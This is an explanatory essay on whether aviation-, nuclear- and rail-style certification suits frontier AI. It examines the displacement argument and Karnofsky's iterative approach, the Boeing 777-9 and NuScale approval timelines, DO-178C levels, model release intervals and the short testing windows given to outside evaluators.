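# Certification timescales and frontier AI release cycles: the case against heavyweight safety assurance, and the replies

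## The argument step by step, and the terms it uses

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation, rail and nuclear power use a demanding form called heavyweight assurance, in which independent assessors must accept detailed evidence before anyone may use the system. Some safety engineers want the developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time) to meet a comparable standard. The usual reply is that certification in the older industries takes years while new AI models appear every few months, and that a developer that adopted the old standard alone would stall while less careful rivals carried on. This reply combines several separate claims, and few people hold all of them.

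### What assurance looks like for an aircraft

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers assure the autopilot software that holds an airliner at a set altitude. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, want AI developers to learn from the engineering of critical systems. The engineers begin with the environment, which consists of the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the trained pilots. They write down what the autopilot must do, then look for circumstances in which it could hurt someone, such as the nose pitching down without a command. From these hazards they derive safety requirements, for instance that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. They check that the requirements cover the hazards, then repeat the process, because a remedy can introduce its own hazard (a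 fire suppression system can fail too). After that, they specify how the software will work, build it, verify it against the requirements, and finally argue that all this work is enough.

Verification is slow and expensive, but Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to an earlier step, the check that the safety requirements cover the hazards. They know of no accident caused by a failure in verification, although its methods are mostly code review, static analysis and testing. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes caused by the MCAS flight-control function, where nobody had dealt properly with a fault in a single sensor. Software tools can automate some of the earlier check, but most of it depends on skilled people thinking hard about what might happen.

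Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or an accredited body, that a product meets set safety requirements. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first establishes which regulations and special conditions apply to a new aircraft type, in consultation with the manufacturer. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it does not certify software separately, because the hazards lie in the setting where the software runs. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) presents DO-178C, the industry's guidance on aircraft software, as an acceptable way to comply but not the only one.

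How much evidence the manufacturer must provide depends on the integrity level, a grade that reflects how bad a function's failure would be. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* lists five levels for aircraft software, from A, where failure could destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. DASA, the Australian defence aviation regulator, bases the level on the worst credible failure and requires the software to meet more certification objectives at higher levels. Flight-control software therefore needs far more evidence than cabin entertainment software.

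Bloomfield and Rushby give 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one failure in a billion hours, as the kind of rate that extreme risks require. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so ordinary testing cannot show the rate directly. Confidence has to come largely from understanding how the system works, and engineers lack that understanding of machine-learning models.

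### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch one for an AI model. The objective is that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence consists of capability tests and reports from outside experts who attacked the model. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, and the developer must write a new case once improvement exceeds that allowance. They do not claim that this sketch would suffice for a real model, but it does show that the burden of proof is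 on those who say a system is safe, since the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The University of York researchers argue that AI developers use the term but have dropped much of the practice, especially its use from the start of development onwards. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners think they do, and some critics fear that they give false comfort.

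A safety case is distinct from a certificate and does not always need a regulator's approval. In nuclear power and rail, Buhl and colleagues note, a regulator must approve a safety case before granting a licence, but a company can also write one solely for its own board. Evidence that certification takes years therefore does not by itself show that producing a safety case does.

### The premises

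No single author sets out the whole argument against heavyweight assurance. Assembled from several, it runs as follows.

1. Certification of the kind that aviation, rail and nuclear power require takes years.
2. Developers replace their frontier models within months.
3. A developer that required such certification before each release would therefore halt for a long time.
4. If one careful developer halts alone, the lead passes to less careful developers, and total risk may rise.
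5. So no developer should adopt heavyweight assurance alone.

The displacement argument is the claim that when a careful developer delays, development shifts to less careful ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, comes closest to stating the second half of the list. He expects that a company that paused until it could make a high-assurance safety case would pause for years and lose its place at the frontier, and he thinks a notably careful company should often not pause on those terms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the test case because it published an early policy on when to hold back a model and has since changed what it promises about stopping when other developers don't.

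The claim about certification times comes from industries that already know how to assure their products. Nobody has a finished method for assuring a frontier model, so nobody can measure how long it would take. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI researchers have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its method, and that the risks of a general-purpose model are intractable to assess until someone defines the conditions in which it is meant to operate. She proposes defining them, as makers of self-driving cars do when they state on which roads and in what weather a car may drive itself. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that the developer of a general model does not know the environment in which customers will use it, which makes the early steps of the aircraft process hard to carry out. Specification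 and verification are hard too, because the model's behaviour is learned. The obstacle is partly a lack of knowledge, which a slower release schedule would not remove unless someone used the time to do the research.

Long certification can delay releases without halting development. Suppose, purely for illustration, that certification took three years and a developer finished a new model every four months. If assessors could work on many models at once, the developer would still release one every four months, but each would come out three years late, by which time the developer would have finished nine newer ones. That delay might be commercially ruinous, but research and training could continue throughout. It becomes a halt if assessors are scarce and models queue, or if approval is required before training. Buhl and colleagues mention that a safety case can inform the decision to begin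 a training run as well as the decision to deploy, and a developer that needed approval to begin a run would have to stop while it waited.

The word "alone" also limits the conclusion. If every serious competitor had to meet the same standard, the displacement argument would no longer apply, however long certification took. Someone who accepts all five statements can still favour a law that binds the whole industry, precisely because they think no company should go first.

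### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People who make the argument from speed sometimes establish a weak conclusion but assert a stronger one. The weak conclusion is that assessors cannot certify every release of a frontier model in the old way. It needs little more than the claims about certification times and release intervals (here, the time between one frontier model and the next from a single developer), and it is hard to resist if both are true. The strong conclusion is that developers should not adopt heavyweight assurance. It also needs the displacement argument, a reason to think that no rule will bind their rivals, and a reason to think that independent acceptance of detailed evidence cannot take a faster form.

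Bloomfield and Rushby accept something like the weak conclusion and reject the strong one. They say that assurance cases need frequent updates because of uncertainty about AI, and they report that a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that automating more of certification is feasible, though some of the tools are immature. They also want more rigour as developers put AI to more significant uses. They treat the pace of AI as a reason to write and check cases faster, but not to lower the standard those cases must meet.

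### Karnofsky's alternative

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), an essay from December 2024, is the clearest statement of a different course. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He writes about the immaturity of the science, and does not rest his case on certification times or make the displacement argument.

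He thinks policymakers face a dilemma. The main risks of AI are poorly understood, so early rules may be bad, but waiting may mean living with high risk. Research would help, but he thinks a mature understanding could easily take decades. Some people want to hold back AI development until risk management matures, and others want to hold back regulation until then. Because this could take so long, he finds both positions less appealing and less realistic than they first sound.

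Karnofsky explains the difficulty by contrasting AI with nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quantifies risk, which it can do because its assessments cover a limited set of events, those that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug approval is similar, since trials measure effects on health indicators that investigators choose in advance. AI risk assessment has no similarly defined scope. To assess the risk that a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, Karnofsky says, an assessor would want to know which parts of the work AI can speed up, for which weapons and which kinds of people, how to tell whether a given model has the ability, and how to stop the wrong people from using or stealing it. The worry concerns future systems, so there are no past incidents from which to estimate frequencies. Good answers may not be available until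 dangerous systems exist, and he admits that the risks may already be significant by then.

Bloomfield and Rushby partly answer this contrast by pointing out that nuclear engineers also face endless possible events. The engineers cope by defining a justified worst case along each dimension, such as the largest credible tsunami, and designing against it. The boundary that Karnofsky admires is therefore partly their own creation. But Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may be difficult to list enough such events for AI, and to that extent much of Karnofsky's point still holds.

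Karnofsky proposes "early release and iteration", a common practice among software companies, as a way to develop safety rules. A company publishes a rough set of rules, tries to follow them, notices what fails and revises them. His examples are if-then commitments, under which a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and promises stronger protections if it finds them. He had presented these three months earlier, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), as a way to prepare for risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Google DeepMind called its version exploratory, OpenAI marked its own "Beta", and Anthropic described its first policy as a current best guess. Karnofsky counts this candour as a merit.

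He concedes that such practices will often lack explanation and justification, and that nobody should confuse them with risk management in mature industries. He also concedes that the commitments of the time were vague in places, that companies had published few revisions, and that many developers had published nothing. He asks critics to judge companies less by an absolute standard and more by how often they revise their commitments and whether they resolve the questions they leave open. This request rests on his view in late 2024 that a developer that dropped its preliminary commitments would not have replaced them with rigorous ones, and would more likely have put off risk management altogether.

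Governments cannot iterate so easily, because every change to a law means another political fight. Karnofsky therefore suggests laws that set general requirements, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to companies. He also suggests public institutes that can publish advice but have limited powers, and broad guidance to courts on liability. He hopes that imperfect practice will be the fastest way to get the data that thorough work depends on, so his position on heavyweight assurance is closer to "not yet" than to the strong conclusion.

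The argument is weakest on the kind of feedback that iteration provides. A company that tries out its rules on today's models soon learns whether its tests are workable and whether staff follow the procedure. It learns much less about whether it has set a danger threshold in the right place, since the evidence for that may arrive only with the dangerous model, as Karnofsky acknowledges. Bloomfield and Rushby add, from their own field, that reliability in critical systems differs from everyday reliability by orders of magnitude, and that engineers need different methods to achieve it, not just more effort with everyday ones. On that view, a developer could revise its policy every month and still fall far short of what an aircraft regulator would accept.

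The essay dates from December 2024. By July 2025, when he recorded the interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky had joined Anthropic. In the interview, he argued that a frontier company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures for others to adopt and by trying out policies that regulators could later mandate. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still found no stable scientific consensus, which they attributed to the pace of technological change. They also judged that emerging safety practices are often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine it. Iteration had not resolved these problems by early 2026, though fourteen months is a short trial for a method that Karnofsky contrasted with decades of research.

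## Where the years go in aviation, rail and nuclear certification

People who say that certification takes years usually mean the time between a manufacturer's application and the authority's approval. Engineers may spend much of that time designing and building the product, and some of it repairing faults that tests exposed. The argument from speed depends instead on how much time certification adds to a project that would have taken years anyway. Nobody records that added time directly, but the dates of individual projects help to estimate it.

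### The Boeing 777-9

Boeing applied for approval of its 777-9 airliner on 6 December 2013, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2019). The aircraft is legally a derivative of the older 777, so Boeing asked the FAA to amend the older aircraft's type certificate, the document that approves a design. The first 777-9 flew on 25 January 2020, as Shepardson (2021) reported in *Boeing 777X 'realistically' will not win certification approval before mid-2023*. In October 2026, almost thirteen years after applying, Boeing was still working towards approval. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, hopes it will come early in 2027, according to Air Data News' *Boeing 777-9 certification slips into 2027, FAA chief suggests* (2026).

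Even the starting date is uncertain. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2018), a notice about the same aircraft, gives 12 May 2015, while other notices give 30 September 2018 and 19 August 2022. A likely explanation is a US rule that an application to change a large airliner's certificate expires after five years. A manufacturer that needs longer can extend the application, but must then meet the regulations in force on a later date, no more than five years before approval. The 2018 date would fit an approval by September 2023, and the 2022 date an approval by August 2027. If so, a delay can lead to further delay, because newer regulations may require new evidence.

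About six of the thirteen years passed before the first flight, and any new airliner needs years of design and construction. During the same period the FAA wrote safety standards, which it calls special conditions, for features that its regulations did not cover. The 777-9's carbon-fibre wings have folding tips, and the FAA proposed conditions for them in *Special Conditions* (2017) on 1 November that year. It published the final version six and a half months later, on 18 May 2018.

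Another condition concerns the electronic flight controls. Because the pilot's controls have no direct link to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, a pilot may not notice that a surface has almost reached its limit. The FAA required a warning that would not become a nuisance during deliberate sharp manoeuvres. The condition took three months from proposal to publication, in the summer of 2019, and received no comments. The FAA could draw on standard requirements that a committee of regulators and industry representatives had already developed. Both conditions were complete before the aircraft flew, so neither explains much of the delay.

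The next stage did involve a long wait. AviationPros' *Citing a Serious Flight Test Incident and Lack of Design Maturity* explains that FAA staff cannot join test flights and collect certification data until the agency issues a type inspection authorization. Boeing's delegated unit, company engineers and managers who act on the FAA's behalf, asked for this authorization in April and May 2021. According to AirInsight, the unit's head acknowledged in his requests that software for the aircraft's core computers was incomplete.

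The FAA refused on 13 May 2021. Ian Won, acting manager of the branch that oversees Boeing, wrote that the aircraft was not ready even for a limited first round of tests. The FAA had not received a preliminary safety assessment. Boeing's reviews of how it had developed the core computers had slipped by more than a year, and a supplier's safety analysis had wrongly reused data from the 787. During a flight on 8 December 2020, the aircraft had pitched without a command, the hazard Bloomfield and Rushby use as their example. The software fix was still to come, and Boeing had not yet shown the FAA how it would carry out all the corrective actions.

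Won also explained that an early start would not save time because Boeing was still changing the design, and engineers would have to analyse the effects of each later change and repeat some tests. He thought approval in mid to late 2023 was realistic, but even that proved too optimistic. The FAA eventually authorized testing in phases. It cleared phase 4A on 17 March 2026, according to Aeronautics Magazine's *Boeing 777X Certification Delayed Again* (2026), and had approved phase 4B by early June, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Commercial CEO*.

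A responsible manufacturer would have to do most of the work on Won's list even without a regulator. Boeing would still need to correct the pitch fault and establish that its core computers were safe. Other items exist only because of certification, such as the FAA's formal findings and the agreement of its European counterpart on changes to the flight controls. *Boeing 777X Nears Certification, Could Fly Passengers By Mid-2026*, on the travel blog One Mile at a Time, also lists production problems, engine problems, the pandemic, a strike and closer government oversight among the causes of delay. AviationPros' *Boeing Won't Increase MAX Production Rate Again This Year, Ortberg Says* (2026) reports that Boeing's chief executive mentioned an engine issue again in September 2026. These causes overlap, so each year cannot be assigned to a single cause, but paperwork plainly does not account for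 all thirteen years.

### How DO-178C sets the amount of software evidence

The core computers that worried the FAA host about 56 functions, some of them critical to flight. For each function's software, DO-178C sets 71 objectives at Level A, the highest integrity level, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C, 26 at Level D and none at Level E. An objective might require that the software's requirements be accurate and consistent, or that tests exercise its code thoroughly.

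The number of objectives falls by only nine between Levels A and C, then by 36 between C and D. The top three levels differ more in how strictly engineers must meet the objectives. Someone other than the developer must check 30 objectives at Level A, 18 at Level B, five at Level C and two at Level D. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same principle for critical systems in general, where the required independence between developers and verifiers varies with criticality.

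The tests also become more demanding. At Level C, they must run every statement in the code. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose that software permits an action only if three conditions are all true. Two tests would satisfy Level B, one with all three true and one with at least one false. Level A needs at least four, one with all three true and one with each condition false in turn. Testing all eight possible combinations would be manageable here, but a decision with 20 conditions has more than a million combinations, while the Level A method can need as few as 21 tests.

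DO-178C does not specify how long any of this work should take. A manufacturer can reduce the work by designing the aircraft so that a software failure does less harm, or by separating critical functions from the rest. When functions share computers, as on the 777-9, engineers must also show that a fault in a minor function cannot disturb a critical one. The shared platform therefore needs strong evidence of its own, and delays to the platform can hold up every function that runs on it.

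### NuScale's reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) approval of NuScale's small modular reactor is easier to divide into stages. NuScale was in contact with the NRC for years before it applied, and in July 2012 it sent the regulator an analysis of where its design departed from the usual ways of meeting the regulations. It applied by letter almost four and a half years later, on 31 December 2016, and the NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017 (NRC, 2020). The application ran to 12,000 pages, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* (2020), and the department had provided more than $400 million since 2014 to speed up the development of such reactors.

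The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* lists when each phase ended. Staff completed a preliminary evaluation and a first round of questions in April 2018, about thirteen months after accepting the application. They finished a fuller evaluation, with some issues still open, fifteen months later in July 2019, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards completed its review of that version the same day. Staff closed the open issues in December 2019. The committee completed a second review in July 2020, and the final report followed on 28 August, eleven days ahead of schedule. The technical review took about 41 months in all.

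NuScale was still designing its reactor during that review. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) records that the company had not finished its piping design when it applied and had not begun some of the analyses that depended on it. The company also lacked tests of a new valve system for emergency core cooling. When it ran them during the review, the results led to numerous design changes, which NuScale and the NRC then had to analyse. Other changes addressed the possibility that emergency cooling would redistribute the boron that suppresses the nuclear reaction, allowing the reaction to restart. The NRC tracked 29 especially difficult issues, some of which arose because the design or its supporting information was incomplete. One late change by NuScale delayed the end of the committee's second review from 23 June to 31 July 2020.

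The 41 months therefore included design work and producing evidence as well as review. NRC staff recommended more discussion before future applications and fewer design changes after submission. They considered the review a success, partly because it met its schedule. Most earlier reviews of reactor designs and combined licences since the 1990s had overrun or taken a great deal of staff time.

The NRC certifies a reactor design by adding it to the federal rules, so NuScale still had to wait for a rule after the technical review. Later applicants can cite a certified design without reopening the issues that the rule has settled. The Department of Energy expected this step to finish by August 2021. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Final rule certifying NuScale SMR design published*, the commissioners voted for certification in July 2022 and the rule took effect on 21 February 2023.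 That was 30 months after the final safety report, and a company that wanted to build a plant still needed a licence for its site.

By then NuScale had raised the output of its modules from the certified 50 megawatts to 77 and had applied for approval of the new version in January 2023, as World Nuclear News' *US regulator completes first SMR design certification rulemaking* reports. The NRC approved the second design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460*. Approval took about 28 months from the application, whereas the first design took almost 44 months to reach its final safety report. This time NuScale asked for a standard design approval, which NRC staff can grant without a new regulation. The staff also already knew the technology, although the dates alone don't show how much that helped.

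| Part of the time | Boeing 777-9 | NuScale's first design | Would it exist without certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design before the main tests or review | About 6 years from application to first flight | At least 4½ years before application | Mostly yes |
| Producing evidence | Before and after first flight | Partly within the 41-month review | Much of it, with less documentation |
| Regulator's review | Alongside design and testing | Within the 41 months | No, though a company could hire outside reviewers |
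| Rework | At least from May 2021, mixed with other causes | Within the 41 months, including one slip of 38 days | Yes, where the faults were real |
| Waiting for a standard or regulation | 3 and 6½ months for two special conditions, during design | 30 months after the technical review | No |

### Rail signalling

European rail signalling follows standards from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. EN 50126 covers managing reliability and safety over a system's life, and EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and their safety cases. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 as the software standard in 2023. Engineers first decide how often they can tolerate each hazard, then give each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. Level 4, the strictest, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

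An interlocking is the equipment that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes for trains. The supplier writes a safety case for the generic product, covering the hardware and basic software wherever anyone uses them. A second safety case covers a type of use, such as a main line under one country's signalling rules. A third covers a particular station, with its own track layout and configuration data. Independent assessors examine each one, but the station's safety case can rely on the other two, so the supplier does not have to prove the basic software safe again for every station.

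The standards specify what evidence a project must produce, but not how long that should take. The EU's 2016 directive on railway interoperability does set one time limit. A national safety authority has at most four months after receiving all the relevant information to decide whether new trackside equipment may enter service. The limit does not cover the development, trials and independent assessment that come earlier. The rules alone can support a claim about how much evidence rail approval requires, but showing that approval takes years would require dates from particular projects, excluding the time spent laying cable and installing equipment.

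### How approved products change

All three industries have separate procedures for changes to already approved products. These procedures matter to the argument from speed because a new AI model may resemble its predecessor in some ways, and because developers change the software around a model between releases.

In US aviation, a minor change is one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. The manufacturer's delegated engineers can approve it without waiting for the FAA. The FAA (2026) describes this delegation as a programme in which authorized organizations perform certification functions on its behalf. It can also retain a subject instead of delegating it, as it did with the 777-9's core computers.

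A major change needs the FAA's approval. The original manufacturer can ask to amend the type certificate, while another company can apply for a supplemental type certificate, which covers a modification such as a satellite antenna or the conversion of a passenger aircraft to carry freight. The applicant provides evidence for the modification and the parts of the aircraft it affects, and relies on the original approval for the rest. This can save a lot of work, but a change can still take years to approve. The 777-9 and the 737 MAX-7 are both legally changes, and the FAA (2026) approved the MAX-7 in August 2026 after almost a decade of review.

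Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations sets out how operators of US nuclear plants determine whether a change needs a licence amendment. Engineers first screen the proposed change by asking whether it could adversely affect a function described in the plant's safety analysis. If not, they record their reasons and may proceed. If it could, they evaluate it against eight criteria, such as whether it would increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident more than minimally, or could create an accident of a different type. If it meets any of them, the operator must obtain a licence amendment first. Any change to the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence, also needs an amendment. Otherwise the operator can make the change without prior approval and include it in a report to the NRC, due at least once every two years.

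Software can be hard to assess under this procedure. Nuclear plants often have several copies of a safety system so that one can work if another fails. If an operator replaces old analogue controls with identical software in every copy, a single programming error might disable them all at once. So the operator has to compare how the old and new systems fail as well as how they normally work, even when the replacement looks like routine modernization.

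EU railways screen changes in a similar way. The company proposing a change considers how serious a failure would be, how new and complex the change is, and whether staff could monitor and reverse it. It also considers other recent changes, so that a series of small ones is not overlooked. If the change is significant, an independent body must assess how the company has managed the risk. For a software update, the supplier traces which requirements and functions the new code affects, repeats the relevant tests and revises the safety case. New configuration data for one station may not alter the generic software, but a new version of that software can affect every station that uses it.

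These procedures save time because someone has already accepted a baseline and engineers can explain what the change affects. The first approval is still needed, and the person who classifies a change as minor carries much of the responsibility for safety. A company under pressure to move quickly has a reason to classify changes as minor, so regulators need to inspect those classifications.

### Attempts to shorten nuclear review

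Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to decide within 18 months on applications to build and operate new reactors, and within a year on applications to keep existing reactors running. Each period starts at the first required regulatory step, and the NRC should pause it only when the applicant is at fault. NuScale's first technical review took more than twice as long as the new 18-month limit, not counting the 30 months that followed.

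The order requires a thorough revision of the NRC's regulations, which the agency has been carrying out in stages. By early July 2026 it had proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026) calls perhaps the most consequential in a generation in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. On 22 October it finalized a narrower rule that lets developers use data from reactors they have tested in federal energy or military programmes when they apply for commercial licences, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Developers must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration and the commercial plant, and the NRC still evaluates the commercial plant independently.

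A further rule, announced on 30 October, sets time limits for contested hearings, in which members of the public or other parties challenge an application. Such hearings often took years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The most complex must now finish within 18 months, others within 12 and the simplest within six. Hearings will also start soon after the NRC accepts a challenge, rather than after staff complete their technical review. The NRC's general counsel expects hearings to end no later than that review.

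The rule also sets time limits for contested hearings on changes to existing plants. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the limit is generally twelve months for licence amendments and six months for certain small increases in a reactor's power. These limits do not measure how long an uncontested change takes. They cover proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026, so there is no record yet of whether it can meet them.

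Holding a hearing during the technical review and reusing relevant test data can both save time without removing a safety check. A fixed time limit on the review is riskier if the regulator lacks experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC has been losing staff at an unusual rate and that the White House has proposed cutting almost 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most experienced employees were leaving. The Union of Concerned Scientists was sceptical of the rule on reusing data, and some opponents feared that it would weaken independent oversight. The NRC replied that its safety requirements had not changed.

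An 18-month limit could also shift work to before the review starts. An applicant that cannot finish its design during the review will have to finish it beforehand, as NRC staff wished NuScale had done. That would probably improve the review and shorten its official duration, but it might shorten the whole project by much less.

### What a duration in years measures

NuScale's certificate took effect just over six years after the company applied. For the last 30 months, the technical review was finished but the regulation was still pending. This is the clearest example here of time that certification added, and it came more from having to issue the approval as a regulation than from the search for safety evidence. NuScale's second application avoided that requirement. An AI regulator could require equally detailed evidence without issuing each approval as a regulation.

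The rest is harder to separate. Some, but not all, of the design work should count as part of certification, because manufacturers that expect an inspection choose familiar designs and write extensive documentation from the start. Some of the burden of certification therefore falls in the years before the regulator does anything visible. The 777-9 and NuScale's reactor both had important new features, so neither case can supply an average for its industry.

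Elapsed time also does not measure effort. A regulator may have a file open for 41 months while its specialists work on other applications or wait for answers. The same work may cause less delay if more people can do it in parallel or if they can begin before the product is complete. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier AI much as the FAA certifies aircraft types, takes the second approach. A developer would need authorization before training a large model. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements and on the experiments to test them, and the developer would run those experiments after training. Some of the certification work would overlap with development, although the initial authorization and the final experiments could still cause delay.

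That proposal also names a reliable set of experiments and a complete list of requirements among its main challenges. The FAA could write a condition for folding wingtips in six and a half months because it already had a large body of rules for wings, and engineers knew how to test wings. An AI regulator would have far less to build on, so its first standards might take much longer than a special condition, even though a model needs no factory or fleet of test aircraft.

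The first premise is therefore true of some major new products, if it refers to the time from application to approval, but that time is not the same as the delay certification would add to an AI release. The cases support a more specific warning that review is slow when the applicant is still changing the product or has not worked out how to show that it is safe. Frontier developers would often be in both positions, and a faster regulator could solve only part of that problem.

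## How often frontier models change, and how much evidence fits between releases

The NRC took 41 months to review NuScale's first reactor design. At the rate of the past two years, the leading AI model would have changed about 25 times in that period. However, a developer can start testing a model before training ends and continue after release, so this comparison alone does not show how much assurance is possible. How much anyone can learn in a few weeks also depends on the kind of evidence they need.

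### Release intervals

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured how long each leading model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score for each model. GPT-4 led for 352 days after OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 and became the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

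This is the release interval for the whole industry, and it makes the frontier look somewhat busier than it is, because Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader. Epoch found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader at the end of June, spans about 12 points. Much of that uncertainty may affect all models alike, but Epoch still expects that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Old scores can also shift as Epoch adds benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), seven of the benchmarks it added in early July feed into the index.

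For a single developer, the interval between releases depends on what counts as a new model. The table below follows one main line of models from each of three companies. The dates are Epoch's, except for GPT-5.6 Sol's, which comes from the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology.

| Developer | First model in the series | Later models, with days since the previous one | Median gap |
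|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | GPT-5.1 (98), GPT-5.2 (28), GPT-5.3 Codex (56), GPT-5.4 (28), GPT-5.5 (49), GPT-5.6 Sol (64) | About 7½ weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025) | Opus 4.1 (75), Opus 4.5 (111), Opus 4.6 (73), Opus 4.7 (70), Opus 4.8 (42) | About 10½ weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (17 June 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (154), Gemini 3.1 Pro (93) | About 4 months, from only two gaps |

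The gaps would be shorter if the table included every model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, from a different line, twelve days after Opus 4.8. A new version is not always more capable, however. GPT-5.1 scored very slightly below GPT-5 on Epoch's index. An assessor still could not treat the two as the same product on that basis, because models with equal overall scores can behave differently on the tasks that matter most for safety.

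### Changes that release dates miss

Developers also change their models between releases. During a single assessment, SecureBio had access to several checkpoints (versions saved during training) of GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported results for the checkpoint it understood to represent the launch version and for a variant of that checkpoint without the usual refusals.

In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna under their existing names. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions, so two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at the same time. OpenAI distinguishes them by month. It classed the August versions as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and applied the same safeguards as before.

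Safeguards change too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it promised to keep searching automatically for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and to fix and retest those that people reported. Each fix changes the system people use, even if the underlying model stays the same, and a change to the software that lets a model use tools can do so too. Some systems are not public, such as the "AI co-mathematician" listed by Epoch AI, which Google DeepMind described in May 2026 but had not released.

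An assessor who treated every such change as a new product would have far more than one to assess every seven weeks, but looking only at named releases could produce evidence about a version that hardly anyone uses.

### How long outside testers get

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with later models. But METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could carry out dangerous projects on their own, had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025.

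The testing windows in 2026 were shorter. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, and OpenAI released the model on 23 April. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, the two organisations agreed on five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The dated windows are all for OpenAI's models, so we cannot tell from them whether Anthropic or Google gives testers longer. Developers also run their own tests, which may start much earlier.

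Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its guidance is that an evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times what SecureBio had with Astra. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has committed to disclosing how long it had access and how any lack of access affected its judgement of the risk.

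Twenty business days is four weeks, and OpenAI's median interval is more than seven, so the pace of releases doesn't by itself explain a four-day window. A developer may settle on the final version only shortly before launch, which leaves less time for testing than the interval suggests. But SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended two weeks before the release, so there was time for a longer test, at least of those checkpoints. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, gave NPR a simpler explanation, that the companies have "all the bargaining power". No law requires them to give outside evaluators access, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it for large developers.

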